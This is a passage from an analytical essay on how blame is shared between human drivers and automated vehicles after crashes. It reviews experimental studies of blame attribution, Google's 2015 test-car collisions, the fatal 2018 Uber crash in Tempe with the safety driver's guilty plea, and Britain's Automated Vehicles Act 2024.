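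One useful test is to ask what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. In Katy, the software would presumably not have driven at 70 down a residential street, so the driver was responsible for the speed. On the Swiss road, leaving the car alone led to the crash. Key Largo is harder because McGee was both pressing the accelerator and failing to watch the road, and a better system might have dealt with the inattention without being able to do much about the acceleration.

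Even in the Katy crash, the test shows what caused the speed but not how much the driver deserves blame. He told police that he had passed out, and if that is true, he might have pressed the pedal without choosing to. The Next Web's summary says the NTSB said the driver caused the crash, but the preliminary report describes what happened and does not yet give a cause. Fortune (2026) wrote more carefully that the finding suggested the software was not to blame.

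### Whom people blame in experiments

Court cases are few and each has its own facts. Psychologists can hold the facts fixed and change only who was driving. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans recruited online to read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In their second study, 779 people each read about one of four kinds of car. In the most relevant story, the driver keeps the car on course towards the pedestrian and the monitor, if there is one, fails to step in. Participants rated the person in the car and either the car or its maker from 0 to 100, for blame and for causing the death. These are the average ratings, with the two questions combined:

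| Who drives, who monitors | Person in the car | Car or its maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, person monitors (as with Autopilot) | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine drives alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

The person's rating barely falls when they monitor instead of drive. The machine's rating drops by 16 points when a person could have stepped in.

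The other main study, with 786 participants, included a car with two human drivers. The human monitor scored 74.0 beside another human and 72.7 beside a machine, so working with a machine did not increase the blame on the human. Instead, participants blamed the machine less when it worked with a human. This is closer to Elish's remark in Slate that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system than to her image of a person absorbing everyone else's fault. The reduction also appeared only when both parties had made a mistake. A machine that wrongly swerved into a pedestrian while its human partner did nothing wrong scored 84, against 87 for a human who did the same.

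Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car had erred. The Benavides jury did assign Tesla the smaller share of the blame, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which is hard to call lenient.

These stories give little information about whether the person could realistically have prevented the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and dropped 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a car that has driven itself for a long time suddenly asks the driver to take over, the driver fails, and the car crashes. The driver was either paying attention or had been distracted for a shorter or longer time, whether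 on purpose (by a podcast menu or news articles) or by a wandering mind.

Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware and less able to take control, but still blamed them. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. In the statistical model, the vehicle's responsibility rating was about 65 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. The driver's perceived ability to take over had no statistically significant effect on the driver's rating. Given the margin of error, there could still be a modest effect, with a driver seen as 50 points less able rated at most about 12 points less responsible.

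This is the closest anyone has come to testing the essays' central claim, that blame does not follow control, but there are two reasons for caution. First, most participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how badly people supervise machines. Second, many participants explained their ratings with the respectable reason that the driver had chosen to use the system and had agreed to supervise it, which is the argument the Kansas court used against Baker.

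Later work suggests that a control can shift blame even if nobody uses it. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes experiments published in *Cognition*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerves into traffic in 2035. Half were told that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had not been using. They condemned the owner more, and held the manufacturer less liable, than the other half did, though the Norwegians still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. In another experiment, most of the 97 American participants wanted a manual mode even if it raised the price by 10% and the software drove better than they did. Designers therefore seem to have the incentive that Elish and Hwang attributed to them.

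People can also blame a human less when a machine is involved. In the experiments in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a human driver with an AI assistant that was either active or switched off. After a crash, they rated the human 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, on a scale wider than 100 points. People do divide responsibility, as comparative fault requires, but it is still unclear whether they assign enough to the machine.

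### Woods's objection

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people are too hard on machines. He collects examples from medicine, courts, war and roads in which people prefer a worse human to a better machine. He notes that human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona in 2018 and hardly any of those deaths made the news, while a single crash involving self-driving technology makes headlines around the world. If Woods is right, a public that blames drivers for Autopilot's failures is at least not turning against a technology that could save lives.

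*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) offers some support. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people read about a human or a machine making the same mistake while driving alone, and blamed the machine more. The differences were small, and in the second study the result was inconclusive for simple situations. The table above shows no such gap, with scores of 75.7 for a person driving alone and 75.6 for a machine driving alone.

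The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Woods is mostly concerned with machines that replace people, and Elish with machines that people must supervise. People may blame a machine harshly when it replaces someone and mildly when someone supervises it, which is roughly the pattern across the studies. Woods also grants that people sometimes rely on machines too much, as Thomann did.

Better average safety also wouldn't settle who should pay when the system fails. A car that halves the number of crashes could still leave its owners with the bill for the rest. Woods's main figures for Tesla are weak in any case. He cites the company's claim of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on, against a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles, and concludes that the cars crash about seven times less often. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes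 are rarer per mile, and a person was supervising for all of those miles, so some unknown part of the record is due to drivers who braked in time.

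## Google's and Uber's test cars

Elish's metaphor is mainly about people who supervise machines, but both essays also apply it to other motorists who collide with automated cars. Their example is Google, which in June 2015 published a list of every accident its test cars had been in since May 2010. There were 12, all minor, in about 1.8 million miles of driving. Google (2015) wrote, "Not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident."

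### The cars behind Google's cars

Both essays report that ten of the 12 collisions were rear-end collisions. In Quartz, Elish and Hwang suggest that such collisions may be common on the streets around Palo Alto, or that Google's cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than people expect, so that the motorists behind misjudged them. In the second case, there was a misunderstanding between the car and the motorist, and the motorist took all the blame. Elish repeats the idea in Slate and in her 2019 article, always as a possibility.

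Consumer Watchdog, an American public interest group, had already suggested something similar. Tharakan (2015), in *Google to Issue Monthly Reports on Self-Driving Car Accidents*, quoted the group's view that the cars might "stop more quickly than human drivers expect". Google replied that most of its cars had been standing still when someone hit them.

Google's descriptions of the accidents mostly support this reply, but they don't match the essays' count. Other drivers hit Google's cars from behind eight times, the same figure LaFrance (2015) gave in *When Google Self-Driving Cars Are in Accidents, Humans Are to Blame*. In a ninth accident, a Google employee running an errand drove into the back of a stopped car. The essays may have reached ten by also counting an accident in which a driver rolled through a stop sign and hit the rear corner of a Google car.

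More importantly, a person was driving the Google car in four of the eight cases, so the software can't have confused anyone in those. (Slate mentions only one accident with a human driving, in a parking lot. There were five, and none of Google's descriptions mentions a parking lot.) In three of the other four, the Google car had stopped at a light or in traffic, and in one of those the vehicle behind it had been pushed forward by another.

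Only one accident really resembles the essays' conjecture. In April 2015 a Google car turning right at a red light crept forward for a better view, stopped for an approaching vehicle, and had barely started moving again when the driver behind hit it at about 5 miles per hour. That driver also wanted to turn right, and may well have assumed the Google car was going ahead with its turn.

The mileage figures don't support the conjecture either. Google's cars had covered about 1.01 million miles under software control and 0.80 million with a person driving. Other drivers rear-ended them four times in each mode, which is a slightly lower rate per mile when the software was driving. Four collisions in each mode are far too few to prove anything, but an effect strong enough to explain the whole pattern should have shown up.

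### Share of crashes and rate of crashes

The pattern persisted. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reports that another vehicle hit the automated car from behind in 73% of crashes in autonomous mode, and that rear-end collisions of every kind make up 33% of American crashes.

A car that rarely causes a crash will mostly be in crashes that other people cause, so this comparison is less damning than it sounds. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 study of self-driving cars' crash reports, relies on the same arithmetic. When one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share shrinks and the other types make up more of what remains. To find out whether automated cars provoke collisions, one has to know how often people hit them per mile.

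California requires companies to report every crash of a self-driving test car, however slight. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study commissioned by Google, points out that the record for ordinary cars is incomplete. Few drivers would report an accident like one of Google's 12, in which a passing car's mirror brushed a sensor and neither was damaged.

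There is also an objection of principle, which is that the driver behind chooses the gap. The car in front may have to brake for a child or a dog, so drivers are supposed to leave room for stops they can't predict. ITS International's *Self driving car safety perspectives* quotes Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, as saying that there is often little the driver in front can do to avoid being hit. If he is right, the motorists were blamed in proportion to their control, and they were not a moral crumple zone. The objection is weaker when the car in front stops for no good reason, and comparative fault allows a court to assign that car's operator a share of the fault.

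Newer data suggest that the car in front has some influence on rear-end crashes, though in the opposite direction from the one Elish and Hwang feared. Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The first figure is much larger, as one would expect if the driver behind has most of the control, but the second should be close to zero if that driver had all of it. Perhaps Waymo's cars brake earlier and more smoothly, although differences in roads and reporting could account for part of the gap.

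Waymo's own figures also support this. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company's latest data cover more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Serious-injury crashes were down 95%. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, so if the cars were injuring many people by confusing other drivers, the totals would include those injuries.

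None of this shows how Google's cars behaved in 2015. The conjecture may have been true of a few slow bumps like the one that April, but it has turned out to be a poor explanation of the general pattern.

### Handoffs and the bus

In Slate, Elish praises Google for turning to cars that would not need a person to take over, after the company concluded that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem.

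Its test cars still carried safety drivers, though, and one was on board on 14 February 2016, when a Google car in Mountain View moved into the side of a passing bus. The car was doing about 2 miles per hour, and nobody was hurt. The software had predicted that the bus would give way, and the safety driver had expected the same. Google accepted some of the responsibility. This is a better example of miscommunication between a driverless car and a human driver than anything in the 2015 list, and here the company took part of the blame. Slate, four months later, mentions it only as "the most recent accident". (Elish made a slip on this point in 2019, writing that Google attributed "all except one" of the accidents to its car, when she evidently meant the reverse.)

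### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars had a similar record at first. In the 18 months before March 2018, they were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The figures come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the more serious crash that followed in March 2018.

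On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own software, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
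| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
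| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm, and a plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for this.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

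The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are a best case. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and was leaving Volvo's braking on, which showed that the conflict could be solved.

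### Rafaela Vasquez

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the impact. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

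She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Video from the car seemed to support her, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact, but the road was much brighter than it looks in the video. When police repeated the approach slowly at night, the officer driving could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

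Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the self-driving system, but its log showed no interaction at the time. In court five years later, her lawyers said instead that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. No jury ever had to decide between these accounts, but in both she was looking at a screen and not at the road.

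Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez, who had driven the same loop in autonomous mode 73 times and received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

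This is an unusual form of the automation paradox. Vasquez had the skill to brake, but the machine's good record had made her less attentive. The investigators called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

### From early suspicion to a guilty plea

Vasquez was blamed early. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief telling a reporter that, on a preliminary view, "the Uber would likely not be at fault", without ruling out charges against the safety driver. Elish adds that news coverage moved from the car to the driver once the videos came out. She gives examples but no count, as she does with Flight 447. The chief's remark is still stronger evidence than a headline, because it came from the head of the force investigating the death.

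In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of any real defence against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal fault, but its ordering of the causes resembles the one Elish objects to, with the nearest human first and the system after.

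Elish (2020) returned to the case in *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?*, a short essay published on 15 June 2020 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. She calls the crash a moral crumple zone that emerged "in real time", and asks whether it is right to hold Vasquez accountable but not Uber or the state that allowed the tests. The question is fair, but she is too kind to Vasquez on the facts. She repeats the claim that Vasquez was monitoring the car's display without mentioning that investigators had rejected it seven months earlier.

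Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide three months after the essay, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer told the court that with only one person in the car, it was "not a question of if but when" such a crash would happen. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

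Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its test cars from Arizona, where the governor had suspended its testing. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. MIT Technology Review called Uber "exonerated", and Elish's essay uses similar language, but declining to charge a company does not establish its innocence.

Vasquez can be called a moral crumple zone without being excused. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up, so her conduct is much harder to defend than that of the Flight 447 pilots, who were looking at their instruments but could not make sense of them. But Uber had designed its car to hold back its brakes in an emergency, relying on her to act, and had not designed it to alert her when she needed to. The company was responsible for that choice and for leaving her alone in the car, but only she was prosecuted over the death.

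### Outside motorists and an employee

Blame fell on other motorists in Google's case and on an employee, Vasquez, in Uber's. The evidence gives Vasquez a better excuse than the motorists, even though Uber had trained and paid her to watch, while they had never agreed to supervise anything and had no way of knowing how the software would behave. Most of the motorists ran into a car that was stationary or driven by a human, and the damage was mostly minor. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a felony after a crash in which investigators found serious faults in the software and the company.

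An employee is also easier to blame than a stranger, because her employer writes the rules and holds the recordings that prove she broke one. Uber's ban on phones was sensible, but the company did little to enforce it until something went wrong.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, protects some of these people by creating the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits at the controls while an authorised car drives itself. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so Milton Packin's defence to a speeding charge would succeed. The company that obtained the authorisation is answerable instead. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime.

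The protection covers only cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Driver assistance does not qualify, so a British driver in the position of George McGee, whose Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon, would get no immunity. A safety driver like Vasquez would not get it either, because a safety driver's job is to watch a system that is not yet safe enough to drive unwatched.

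When the car asks the person to take over, their immunity lasts for a set transition period and then ends, even if they have not responded. The car must give adequate warning, which Uber's did not, but how well this works will depend on the length of the period and what the person was doing when the request came. Other duties, such as insuring the car, stay with people throughout.

The Act deals with criminal liability for driving. Compensation falls under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

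The immunity is not yet in force. The government has said it aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.
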